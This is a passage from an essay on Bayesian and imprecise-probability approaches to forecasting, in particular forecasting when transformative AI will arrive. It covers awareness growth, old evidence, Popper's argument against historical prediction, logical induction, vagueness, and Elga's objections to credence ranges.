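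The same difficulty arises when a forecaster updates on evidence. Suppose a magnetic pilot plant fails its test, and she had given this failure a probability of 0.3 if magnets will succeed first and 0.6 if lasers will. Her new credences also depend on how probable the failure was under "something else".

| Chance of failure under "something else" | Magnets | Lasers | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
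| 0.2 | 41% | 49% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 40% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 29% | 35% | 35% |

The ratio of magnets to lasers is 5 to 6 in every row, so she has learned something definite about the routes she can describe, but much less about how likely a surprise is. "Something else" includes both a machine that succeeds after magnets prove hopeless and one that is merely cheaper than a working magnetic plant. The failure was likely in the first case but not in the second, and she has little basis for weighting the two.

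### When a third route appears

Now an engineer suggests compressing the fuel with pistons. The forecaster has thought of something new without running an experiment or seeing a result.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, explain why conditionalization doesn't cover this. Under that rule, a person becomes certain of what she has learned, and her credences given that fact stay as they were. Both parts of the rule require a claim she could already consider, and she couldn't yet consider "the first plant will use pistons". She might revise in three ways.

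| | Magnets | Lasers | Pistons | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 30% | | 20% |
| Takes pistons out of the catch-all | 50% | 30% | 12% | 8% |
| Keeps the catch-all at 20% and shrinks the named routes | 40% | 24% | 16% | 20% |
| Takes pistons out of lasers | 50% | 18% | 12% | 20% |

All of these obey the axioms of probability. In the first revision, she treats pistons as one of the surprises she had allowed for. In the second, she treats the suggestion as a sign of more surprises to come, which is reasonable if it took only an afternoon to think of this one.

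Ngo thinks this gap includes most of science. Bayesians measure evidence in bits, where one bit rules out half the possibilities, so 30 bits would single out one theory in a billion. He argues that if every PhD in fundamental physics had contributed one usable bit on how to unify quantum physics with general relativity, physicists would have succeeded long ago. They haven't, in his view, because the hard part is constructing a theory that could be right.

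### Keeping the old ratios

The best-known rule for new possibilities comes from the economists Karni and Vierø (2010). *Reverse Bayesianism* defines each possible state of the world by the outcome every action would have. Two actions, each with two possible outcomes, give four states. Discovering a third outcome raises the number to nine, and discovering a third action instead raises it to eight. Columbus discovered a new outcome, because he could allow for shipwreck or having to turn back, but not for finding a continent he had never heard of. Enrico Fermi's first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in 1942, was a new action, because people already knew about outcomes such as electricity and explosions.

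Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery doesn't change which of two bets a person prefers, if the bets differ only in states she already knew about. From this and the usual axioms of expected utility they prove that her credences in any two old states, A and B, must keep the same ratio:

new P(A) / new P(B) = old P(A) / old P(B)

This rule adds possibilities and scales down the probabilities of the existing ones in proportion. It is named for reversing Bayes' rule, which removes possibilities and scales up the rest in proportion. The first two revisions in the table follow it, since the ratio of the probabilities for magnets and lasers stays at 5 to 3.

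Karni and Vierø admit that the rule doesn't determine how much probability pistons should get. They reply that ordinary Bayesians don't explain where priors come from either. That's fair, but the forecast can still vary widely depending on the probability she chooses. Suppose she gives "something else" a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, which makes her original forecast 52%, and thinks a piston machine would have a 90% chance. If all her old credences shrink in proportion, giving pistons 5% raises the forecast to 54%, while giving them 50% raises it to 71%.

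Keeping the ratios also looks wrong in some cases. In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) imagines a guest who hears someone singing in the shower. The guest knows of two residents, the landlord and his tenant Bob, and gives each a 50% chance of being the singer. Then it occurs to her that there might be a second tenant. She should presumably still consider the landlord and Bob equally likely, and so become more than 50% confident that the singer is a tenant.

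Mahtani's other example is a fair ten-pence coin. Someone who thinks that every such coin has a lion on the tails side gives heads and the lion 50% each. She then realises that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. This time she should keep heads and tails equally likely, and give the lion a lower probability than heads.

Before the new thought, the credences in the two cases had the same structure. "A tenant" had the same credence as "Bob", and "tails" had the same credence as "the lion". Applying the ratio rule to every pair of claims would keep these credences equal, leaving none for the second tenant or for Stonehenge. If the rule applied only to some pairs, those pairs would have to differ between the two cases, and we couldn't tell which they were from the old credences.

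The fusion forecaster has the same problem. To add pistons to her forecast, she has to remember why she gave lasers 30%. If the number was an opinion about lasers in particular, adding pistons shouldn't change the ratio of magnets to lasers. But if it was an opinion about compressing the fuel, and lasers were the only method she had heard of, she should divide the 30% between lasers and pistons, as the last row of the table does, and the ratio should change.

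Philosophers disagree about how much this damages Bayesianism. Mahtani thinks that people have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered, and that this explains why the guest would be astonished to find a second tenant in a flat she knew well but only mildly surprised to find one in a flat she had never visited. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, distinguishes revising the set of possibilities from assigning credences to them, and holds that we need a theory of the first before any rule for the second. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the orthodox view, arguing that a person who thinks of a new possibility is learning to draw finer distinctions. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, writes that epistemologists still have no satisfactory account. Forecasters have to work without one,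 but they can say which of their credences they meant to hold fixed.

### Credit for what everyone already knew

A new theory often explains old facts. When general relativity accounted for a shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't fully explain, astronomers had known about the shift for decades. This looks like strong support for general relativity. But everyone's credence in the observation was already 1, and, as *Problem of old evidence* points out, it is hard to see how anyone could update on it again. If a person is already certain of a fact, its probability is 1 under every hypothesis she takes seriously, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her credences don't change. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this problem in 1980.

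A natural repair is to ask how probable the fact would have been if she hadn't known it. She then has to imagine a different state of knowledge and consider whether someone designed the theory to fit the fact. The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017) that Mercury's orbit was good evidence precisely because it was old. People had long tried to explain it, and all their explanations were ad hoc.

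In Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data, old evidence counts as much as new evidence, because writing known results into a theory lowers its prior probability by as much as it raises the likelihood. The method halves a program's prior for each extra binary digit in its length. Suppose a theory treats ten past yes-or-no results as coin tosses, so that it gives them a joint probability of 1 in 1,024. Adding ten digits that list the results would raise the likelihood by a factor of 1,024 and lower the prior by the same factor, leaving the product of the two unchanged. If three extra digits were enough to produce all ten results, the product would rise by a factor of 128.

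Nobody can measure the length of a theory about AI in binary digits. Ngo suggests that this is why scientists give a theory some credit for explaining old results but much more for predicting new ones. It makes sense to treat the accelerating curve in the *AI 2027* model the same way, since a curve chosen after seeing the data deserves little credit for fitting them.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, combine several of these ideas in their open-minded Bayesianism. When a new theory appears, they split the catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all, and keep the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities unchanged. However, *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that this method loses the usual guarantee that forecasts will eventually merge with those of the true hypothesis. The guarantee can fail if people keep proposing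 false theories, each invented to fit all the data so far. The paper restores a version of it by treating each new theory as if it had given past data exactly the probability that the forecaster gave them. This prevents false theories from gaining an advantage by fitting past data, but it also denies a true theory any advantage for explaining data that the forecaster had found puzzling.

### Can anyone predict the growth of knowledge?

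Popper had an argument that seems to rule out the whole enterprise. He gave it in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against the idea that history follows laws which allow people to foretell it. In outline:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history by such methods.

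The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Popper defended it by arguing that people can't know today what they will discover only tomorrow. If someone could work out the content of next year's theory and had good grounds for believing it, she would already have discovered it.

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argues that good explanations can't give even the probability of an outcome that depends heavily on knowledge nobody has yet created. Masrani applies the point to forecasting. He allows probabilities for the return of Halley's comet and for volcanic eruptions, which will presumably happen whether or not people learn more about them, but not for superintelligent AI or for mass starvation of the kind Thomas Malthus predicted.

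Popper's argument is convincing about the *content* of a discovery, but someone can forecast the date of a discovery without knowing its content. A person who finishes nine crosswords in ten can be 90% confident of finishing tomorrow's without knowing any of the answers. Similarly, someone in 1941 could have been fairly confident that physicists would soon find out whether a chain reaction can sustain itself, without knowing the answer.

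Deutsch could reply that crosswords are alike, whereas there are no past inventions of transformative AI to count. That is true, but it is the reference class problem again. It makes a credence hard to justify, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue without relying on Popper, but it doesn't show that credences about future knowledge are impossible. Masrani adds that new knowledge can change a risk assessment entirely, even to zero. Bayesians expect this too, since a credence of 35% in arrival by 2040 has to become 0 or 100% if the question is ever settled.

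Karni and Vierø (2016) show how a person could have such a probability. They model people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine, and derive from these people's choices how likely they believe such a discovery is. That belief might be badly wrong, but holding it isn't contradictory.

Malthus's forecast is a good argument for the catch-all. He underestimated how much farming would improve. Someone who had reserved some credence for improvements she couldn't describe would have been less sure of famine, and closer to the truth. Popper's argument also works against confident pessimism about technology. If nobody can know what researchers will discover in the next 30 years, nobody can know that they won't discover how to build transformative AI. His argument is strongest against forecasters who describe in detail how a future breakthrough will work, and it matters less if existing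 methods need only more computing power to produce transformative AI.

### A market of algorithms

Garrabrant induction, also known as logical induction, does not require a list of hypotheses at the start. Its credences are prices in an imaginary market. A ticket on a mathematical statement pays $1 if someone eventually proves it, so a price of 60 cents is a credence of 0.6. The traders are algorithms, and every algorithm that runs reasonably fast eventually joins the market. They join one after another, each with a limited budget. Those that bet well become richer and gain more influence on prices. The method sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

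Two traders have $50 each, and one thinks a statement has an 80% chance of being proved while the other thinks 40%. If both bet to maximize the long-run growth of their money, a contract that pays $1 if the statement is proved will trade at 60 cents. When a proof appears, the first trader has $66.67 and the second has $33.33. Bayes' rule gives the same split, since a Bayesian who began with a credence of 0.5 in each trader's view would now have credences of 2/3 and 1/3.

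Garrabrant's traders need not bet in this way. Unlike Bayesian hypotheses, they can also join late and stay out of markets they have no information about, whereas a Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to everything that might be observed. This makes the traders more like scientific theories, which also cover only some questions. For example, one reader of Ngo's work pointed out that the law of conservation of energy doesn't give the half-life of tritium.

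In 2026 Ngo proposed Garrabrant induction as the basis for a formal theory of scientific reasoning, with traders in the role of theories and their wealth as something like a degree of truth. He had earlier criticised it for assigning credences to propositions, and now thinks that criticism missed the point. He lists several things it still lacks:

- Traders earn money only from new evidence, so a late arrival gets no credit for explaining old facts. Giving it some would seem to mean rerunning the whole market, with the other traders somehow aware that a competitor had come from the future.
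- A trader can grow rich without understanding anything. For example, it could buy "A or B" whenever that ticket is cheaper than the ticket for A alone.
- Scientists repair a theory that has one wrong part and let it keep most of its credit. Traders would need some way to invest in their successors.
- Wealth has to be shared and truth does not. If a nearly true theory divided its money among a hundred slight variations, all hundred would be nearly true and each would be poor.

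Another reader objected that the starting budgets are arbitrary, since the construction works for almost any way of dividing the money. Choosing a newcomer's budget leaves the forecaster with the same question she couldn't answer about pistons. Pistons can enter the market without a catch-all, but the construction doesn't determine how much she should believe in them. She also couldn't run the market, because it includes every fast algorithm.

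### Is a vague claim uncertain or partly true?

"Transformative AI will arrive by 2040" has no clear meaning, and Ngo thinks this lack of clarity is a deeper problem for Bayesians than missing hypotheses. It is one reason he prefers whole models, which can have degrees of truth. Newton's mechanics is closer to the truth than Aristotle's, and general relativity is closer still, but none of the three is exactly true.

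The AI researcher John Wentworth agrees that people should reason with large models, but doesn't think this requires giving up Bayesianism. A Bayesian can treat the meaning of a sentence as a hidden variable, which she never observes directly but can have credences about. For example, a friend who says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years may not have considered whether people who had uploaded their minds to computers would count as extinct, but listeners can still assign probabilities to the different meanings. Wentworth accepts that some of this uncertainty would remain even if listeners knew every physical fact about the friend's brain. He compares it to estimating the temperature of a gas in a simple statistical model, where a little uncertainty remains even after measuring the speed of every particle.

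Ngo answers that vagueness doesn't follow the laws of probability. Suppose Wentworth gives "the Earth is a sphere" a credence of 0.8 to 0.9, to allow for how loosely people use the word "sphere". Every point on a sphere is equally far from its centre, so he should be just as confident that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from the Earth's centre. But that claim is plainly false, because the Earth has mountains. Wentworth could reply that "sphere" has a loose meaning in the first claim and a strict one in the geometry, so the inference switches between meanings. This seems right, but he would still have to explain how context selects a meaning.

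Abram Demski, another AI researcher, takes a position between them. He defends degrees of truth as a step in the right direction, mainly because of self-referential sentences such as "This sentence is false", which can't be simply true or false. If truth is a number *v* from 0 to 1 and the negation of a sentence has truth 1 − *v*, then *v* = 1 − *v*, so the sentence is half true. Degrees also suit words like "bald", where people may disagree about the threshold but still agree that if Jeff is bald, Sid certainly is. But Demski accepts that for Ngo's purposes the result would probably look much like Bayesianism. Ngo has since written that most formal accounts of degrees of truth seem "pretty useless", and that his main point was about models.

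Wentworth's method has a practical advantage for forecasts that specify a date, because it lets a forecaster calculate how much of her uncertainty comes from the question's wording.

### How much width comes from the definition

In his essay for Forethought, Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers on the ground can sensibly plan to rope themselves together inside the cloud and take photographs from above it, but as they climb, the mist thickens so gradually that they can't say when they entered. Ord thinks AI has reached the stage where the boundary is unclear. He mentions the case made in a February 2026 *Nature* article that existing systems already count as AGI. He would set the bar higher, but agrees that the matter is debatable.

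His own term, transformative AI, is also vague. He suggests that it might mean AI that has the power to take over the world, AI that has doubled the rate of progress, or AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. These could happen many years apart. In the table, a hypothetical forecaster gives a date for each and is equally unsure about all three.

| Meaning of "transformative AI" | Average date | Standard deviation |
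|---|---|---|
| Could take over | 2032 | 8 years |
| Has doubled the rate of progress | 2038 | 8 years |
| Has made half of people unemployable | 2050 | 8 years |
| Equal credence in each meaning | 2040 | 11 years |

The definition accounts for 47% of the variance in the last row, but it raises the standard deviation only from 8 years to 11. Its share of the variance grows as she learns more about the technology. If her standard deviation for the date of each event were 3 years, the combined standard deviation would still be about 8 years, and the definition would account for 86% of the variance. Even if she knew all three dates exactly, the combined standard deviation would be 7.5 years. This fits Ord's remark that such concepts become less useful as people get close to them.

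The effect of different definitions is harder to measure in real forecasts, because the people who use them also disagree about AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has a median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a human in any white-collar role, 13 years before Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work. Some of that gap probably comes from the wording. But better definitions would not make everyone agree, since Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave very different answers even to the same question.

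A forecaster can give a separate distribution for each definition, as Kokotajlo does for several levels of AI, so that ambiguity about the definition no longer widens the forecast. A ministry worried about unemployment can then use the distribution centred on 2050 and ignore the other two.

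## Using a range of probabilities instead of one

Even after deciding what "transformative AI" means, a forecaster may feel that nothing she knows favours a 35% chance that it arrives by 2040 over 25% or 50%. Most forecasters pick a number anyway. She could instead say the chance is between 15% and 60%, and decline to narrow it further. Philosophers and statisticians call this approach *imprecise probabilities*.

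People often confuse a range of probabilities with a wide distribution. Ord's 80% interval covers almost a century of possible dates, but he still gives a single probability, about 20%, to arrival within five years. An imprecise forecaster would give a range of probabilities for that same five-year period. She also wouldn't assign probabilities to the numbers in her range. If she thought 15% and 60% were equally likely to be right, she could average them into a single probability of 37.5%.

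She also doesn't mean that she has an exact credence but can't tell what it is. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) rejects the approach but explains its appeal well. In its example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you have to decide how confident to be that the next object will be toothpaste. Better reasoning wouldn't help, because the evidence itself seems too thin to support 54% over 18%.

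### Keynes, Knight and Ellsberg

The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that people can't always rank two probabilities. His diagram, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, shows several paths from impossibility to certainty, and some points on different paths can't be compared. In 1937 he wrote that "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" about matters such as the price of copper in twenty years or the obsolescence of a new invention. Another economist, Frank Knight, made a similar distinction in 1921 between *risk*, where people can measure the probabilities, and *uncertainty*, where they can't.

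Daniel Ellsberg turned the idea into a puzzle about choices in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If people prefer the bet they are more likely to win, no single set of credences explains both choices. The first requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the opposite, since yellow wins in both of the later bets. A range of probabilities can explain both choices if red has a probability of 1/3, blue has anything from 0 to 2/3, and people prefer bets whose chances they know.

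The urn example is evidence of how people choose, but that alone isn't a reason to choose that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions experiments suggesting that the pattern is rarer than most researchers think. It also describes a rival explanation, which is that people suspect that anyone offering them a bet has an advantage.

A better argument for using a range comes from an example by the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. Suppose you know that the players in one tennis match are equally good. In a second match, you have never heard of either player. In a third, you know that one player is far better, but not which one. A conventional Bayesian would probably give each player a 50% chance in all three matches. She can still represent some of the difference between them, because watching a few games would change her probabilities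 far more in the third match than in the first. But when she places a bet, she has no reason to prefer one match to another, and many people think she should be allowed to have a preference.

Technology forecasters face a version of this problem. Spreading probability evenly over the time until arrival, over the logarithm of that time, or over the unknown chance of arrival per year gave a 10%, 50% and 91% chance, respectively, of arrival within ten years. A forecaster who sees no reason to choose one of these spreads can keep all three.

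### A set of distributions over dates

Formally, an imprecise forecaster's state of belief is a set of probability distributions. Each obeys the probability axioms, and she revises each by Bayes' rule. A claim's *lower probability* is the lowest probability that any distribution in the set assigns to it, and its *upper probability* is the highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each have an exact opinion.

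The unknown-rate model can supply the members of the set. In that model, the chance of still waiting after *t* years is *b*/(*b* + *t*), where *b* is the median wait. Earlier, the forecaster simply chose 12 years for *b*. Suppose she now allows every value from 5 to 50.

| | *b* = 5 | *b* = 50 | Her range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival within ten years | 67% | 17% | 17% to 67% |
| Chance for the next ten, after ten empty years | 40% | 14% | 14% to 40% |

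The range has narrowed from 50 points to 26, but she has learned less than she might have, because the standard rule gives her no way to favour the members that predicted better. Ten empty years had a probability of 33% under the member with *b* = 5 and 83% under the member with *b* = 50. A conventional forecaster who began with equal credence in those two would now give the second 2.5 times as much credence as the first, and her probability for a ten-year period would have fallen from 42% to 22%. The imprecise forecaster has to keep 40% as her upper probability.

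The two ends of a range also leave out much of what the set contains. Her chance of arrival within 12 years is 19% to 71%, which overlaps heavily with the range for ten years. Every member of the set assigns a higher probability to arrival within 12 years than within ten, so she considers it more likely, but nobody could tell this from the ranges alone.

### Sets that are too wide to learn

A forecaster who knows nothing might want the widest possible range. In the fusion example, the forecaster's hypotheses were "fast" and "slow", and the pilot plant's success was three times as probable under "fast". Suppose she has a range of credences in "fast", and several such plants succeed, each counting as independent evidence.

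| Credence in "fast" at the start | After one success | After four |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 90% | 25% to 96% | 90% to 99.9% |
| 1% to 99% | 3% to 99.7% | 45% to 99.99% |
| 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |

Bayes' rule can't change a credence of 0 or 1, and every credence in between is the result of updating some other starting credence. So the range in the last row would be the same even after a thousand successes. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*.

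Belief inertia is awkward for people who adopted ranges so that their beliefs would reflect only their evidence. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder argues that if the set includes every credence function compatible with the evidence, new evidence can leave the range of probabilities unchanged in a wide variety of cases. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the resulting dilemma. A forecaster who keeps the full set may be unable to learn, but if she removes some functions so that she can learn, she seems to be relying on something besides evidence.

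The statistician Peter Walley was not troubled by inertia. He thought total ignorance was a trivial state that nobody should expect to be useful, and that a set of probabilities slightly short of it could lead to reasonable conclusions. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia does not affect a large class of imprecise credences.

In the set of distributions over dates, if *b* can be any positive number, the chance of arrival within ten years is anywhere from 0 to 100%. After ten years without arrival, the chance for the next ten can't exceed 50%. The forecaster learns because all her distributions have the same general shape, which is an assumption about how technologies arrive. If she dropped that assumption and allowed every distribution, including one that puts all its probability on year 15, her range for the next ten years would still be 0 to 100%.

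### Two rules for choosing

A conventional forecaster chooses the option with the best expected value. An imprecise forecaster has an expected value for each option under each distribution in her set, and the best option under one distribution may not be the best under another.

Suppose the ministry can afford either the monitoring unit or the law. If transformative AI arrives by 2040 and the ministry has done nothing, the disruption will cost $200 billion. The unit costs $1 billion and would reduce the cost of the disruption to $190 billion. The law costs $40 billion and would reduce it to $100 billion. The adviser's probability that transformative AI arrives by 2040 ranges from 15% to 60%.

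| Expected total cost, in billions | At 15% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $30 | $120 |
| Set up the unit | $29.50 | $115 |
| Pass the law | $55 | $100 |

Under *maximality*, she rules out an option only if some other option does better on every distribution in the set. She rules out doing nothing, because the unit does better throughout the range. The unit and the law both remain, so the ministry may choose either.

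Under the *worst-case expected value* rule, she judges each option by its lowest expected value across the distributions and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. Every option does worst at 60%, so she recommends the law, as she would if 60% were her only estimate. If early arrival were welcome, as it would be for fusion, the rule would tend to make her act on the low end of her range instead.

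### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks no rule for making choices with a range of probabilities is acceptable, so he concludes that a perfectly rational person would always have exact credences. His argument uses two bets on a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 |

Someone offers you bet A and then, immediately after you decide, bet B. You know all this in advance, you care only about money, and your opinion of H doesn't change in between. With an exact credence, you would accept A if it was below 60% and B if it was above 40%, so you would always accept at least one. Suppose instead that your credence ranges from 10% to 80%. The expected value of A then runs from −$5 to +$12.50, and that of B from −$7.50 to +$10. Under maximality, you may refuse A and then B, and finish with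 nothing, even though accepting both would have earned you $5 for certain.

Elga considers several repairs. One is to bet as if your credence were the midpoint, 45%. You would then have to value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, and if your evidence can justify that price, it is hard to see why it couldn't justify a credence of exactly 45%. Another is to narrow your range to fit each choice, so that refusing A commits you to thinking H at least 60% likely. But then you would have to become more confident of rain whenever you put on a raincoat, although choosing a coat is no evidence about the weather.

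Or you might plan to accept B whenever you refuse A. Elga answers with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. After she refuses A, bet B has the same possible payoffs for her as it would if she had never been offered A. He can't see why she would have to accept B in one case and not the other.

Two years later, in response to criticism from Sahlin and others, Elga (2012) withdrew part of this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepting that his argument doesn't work against the worst-case rule. A person who follows this rule and looks ahead sees that if she takes A, she will then want B, because the two together can't lose. If she refuses A, she will refuse B too and gain nothing, so she takes both.

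Other philosophers defend ranges without relying on that rule. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that a person with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. They think a rule can legitimately do no more than *permit* refusing both bets. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also denies that Elga has established his conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, by the same reasoning, no two goods could be incomparable. People who can't rank two very different careers face a similar problem over a series of choices, and few would conclude that everyone must be able to rank all careers.

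Elga's bets are a serious problem for someone who applies maximality to one decision at a time. She can avoid it by comparing whole plans, since under every distribution in her set, accepting both bets is better than refusing both. Sally's case doesn't show that comparing whole plans is a mistake. Once she has refused A, the certain $5 is gone and B is just a gamble, which she may reasonably decline. Her mistake was refusing A without intending to take B.

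### Evidence that makes a range wider

Learning usually narrows a range, but it can also widen it, which philosophers call *dilation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this with Roger White's puzzle about a painted coin. The version below uses a pilot plant instead.

An engineer knows whether the plant met its target. She takes a fair coin, writes the true answer ("met" or "missed") on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, and hides every other difference between the two sides. The forecaster's credence is 10% to 80% that the plant met its target and exactly 50% that the coin will land heads.

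The engineer tosses the coin and it lands with "met" facing up, so it has landed heads if the plant met its target and tails if it didn't. The forecaster's credence in heads must now match her credence in the plant's success, so it goes from 50% to a range of 10% to 80%. If "missed" had come up, the range would have been 20% to 90%. She knew before the toss that either result would make her credence in heads less precise.

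White took this as a sign that ranges are flawed, because a person who knows what she will think tomorrow should normally think it today. Defenders reply that each distribution in the set obeys the martingale rule. For example, the one that gives the plant an 80% chance of success will put heads at 80% if "met" comes up and at 20% if "missed" does, and these average 50%. The range for heads after "met" looks similar to the range after "missed", but the two represent different opinions.

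That reply is correct, but dilation can still cost the forecaster money. Suppose someone offers her a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Before she looks at the coin, the bet is worth $2.50 to her. After she looks, its worst-case expected value is −$7.50 if she sees "met" and −$5 if she sees "missed". By the worst-case rule she would refuse it either way, so she should pay up to $2.50 not to look. Elga mentions that some people find this willingness to pay to avoid relevant information counterintuitive. A conventional Bayesian with the same aims would never pay to avoid information of this kind.

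Dilation also means that the width of a range doesn't reliably measure how little someone knows, because the forecaster has more information after the toss than before it, yet a wider range.

### Grading a range

The Brier score gives a forecaster with an exact credence a reason to report it honestly, but Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no scoring rule that grades with a single number can do the same for ranges.

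The forecast of 17% to 67% shows why. Suppose we grade it by averaging the Brier penalties at its two ends. The penalty is 0.40 if the technology arrives within ten years and 0.24 if it doesn't. The penalties for reporting 42% are lower in both cases, at 0.34 and 0.18, so nobody who cared about her score would report the range. If we instead count only the better end, everyone should report 0 to 100%, which always gets a perfect score because one end matches the outcome.

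A compromise between these doesn't help, because either some exact number scores at least as well as the range whichever outcome occurs, or the scoring is so lenient that some people with exact credences would expect to gain by reporting a range instead. Researchers have proposed weaker standards that a rule for ranges could meet, but the question is still open. For now, nobody can run a forecasting tournament that rewards honest ranges in the way the Brier score rewards honest credences.

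The earlier accuracy argument can't settle whether people should use ranges, because there is no agreed measure of a range's accuracy. But the record of a forecaster who gives ranges is harder to check. If she gives every event a 15% to 60% chance, her forecasts are consistent with anywhere from 15% to 60% of the events happening.

### Should AI timelines be ranges?

Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) uses imprecise probabilities to reach a much broader conclusion than a timelines forecaster needs. He writes about impartial altruists, who aim to make things better for everyone at all times and places. They have to compare the total consequences of their actions, including those in futures that nobody has thought of. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni argues that expected values which account for these futures are too imprecise to compare. *Cluelessness*,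 a summary of the argument, includes a premise "against best guesses": even people who don't calculate exact expected values shouldn't always force themselves to say which action seems better. It concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on the basis of total consequences.

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a post sharing Elga's paper of the same name, Grilo (2026) agrees with Elga and so isn't worried by this conclusion. Elga's bets are relevant to the conclusion because DiGiovanni recommends maximality, but they show only that someone should not pass up a certain gain. An altruist choosing between two strategies with unknown effects over centuries is rarely offered a certain gain.

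DiGiovanni has also applied his view to AI timelines, in an online exchange with other forecasters. He argues that an intuition is only as reliable as whatever produced it, and that forecasters of AGI get little feedback on what they are forecasting. If he were torn between 40 and 50 for the median of some quantity, with no reason to favour either, his range would include both numbers and everything in between. But he thinks AI is progressing fast enough for him to reject 2060 as a median date for AGI if the alternative is 2030.

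One participant replied that this objection applies to stating a median for any unprecedented event, and that forecasters have done reasonably well on increasingly unprecedented ones. DiGiovanni answered that he wants ranges to widen as events become less familiar, with no sharp cutoff. A contributor to the *AI 2027* timelines forecast agreed that nobody can pin down such numbers, but defended exact models because they introduce new ways of thinking about the question and make a forecaster's reasoning easier to follow. DiGiovanni thought that a model with imprecise inputs would be even more transparent, because it would not appear more precise than its makers believe it is.

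He is right that a modeller can easily publish a range, but whether the range matters depends on its width. If 40 and 50 were median waits in years, the unknown-rate model would give a 17% to 20% chance of arrival within ten years, and few decisions depend on that difference. With medians from 5 to 50 years, the chance would range from 17% to 67%, which would affect many decisions. To defend a range that wide, he would have to explain why someone who has studied AI closely can't reject either a 5-year or a 50-year median, when he himself rejects 2060.

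Another Bayesian critic told DiGiovanni that he was making a very strong claim, that *no* single distribution represents what a person knows. A Bayesian who doesn't know a coin's bias can spread her credence over the possible biases, without pretending to expect any particular proportion of heads. Her distribution then captures both her ignorance and how quickly she will learn. DiGiovanni asked the critic in return for his probability that a superintelligence in a thousand years will have values close to those of people alive today, and why exactly that number. The critic's distribution over biases describes ignorance about coins well, but someone still has to choose it, and for the distant future there may be nothing to guide the choice.

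Neither side needs to show that the other is irrational. As *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (2022) notes, the philosopher Jennifer Carr argues that exact credences are permissible even when the evidence is imprecise. If Carr is right, a forecaster may report 35% as long as she doesn't claim that her evidence requires it.

### Where the ends come from

A range of 15% to 60% can be called arbitrary for the same reason as a single probability of 35%, because its ends are also exact numbers. If a forecaster's evidence is too vague to justify 35%, it is presumably too vague to justify 15% and 60%. She could give each end its own range, but those ranges would need ends as well.

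The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a practical answer. A physicist can ignore the moon when calculating the path of a cannonball but not when calculating the tides, and can ignore Venus in both cases. In the same way, a forecaster should make her model of belief only as complicated as the job requires. This is sensible, but it means the ends of the range are still a matter of judgement, so using a range doesn't eliminate arbitrary numbers.

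How much this matters depends on the rule for choosing. Under the worst-case rule, the ministry's decision depends entirely on the upper end of the range. The adviser would recommend the unit if the range were 15% to 43%, and the law if it were 15% to 44%. An exact forecaster has a similar threshold, but she at least claims to believe the probability that determines her recommendation. Under maximality, the ministry may choose either option as long as the range includes probabilities on both sides of the threshold, so moving the upper end from 50% to 60% makes no difference.

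Maximality has the opposite weakness of leaving too much open. If the adviser widened her range to 0 to 100%, maximality wouldn't even rule out doing nothing. Critics call this paralysis, while defenders say the result is accurate because her beliefs don't settle the question. For ordinary technology policy, the defenders have the stronger case, since a range of 15% to 60% was enough to show that the unit is better than nothing. If DiGiovanni is right, his altruist is in a worse position, because her range leaves every option open.

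### The three tests, applied to ranges

An imprecise forecaster can pass the sure-loss test by accepting a bet only if it has a positive expected value under every distribution in her set. Any collection of such bets also has a positive expected value under every distribution, so it can't lose money in every outcome.

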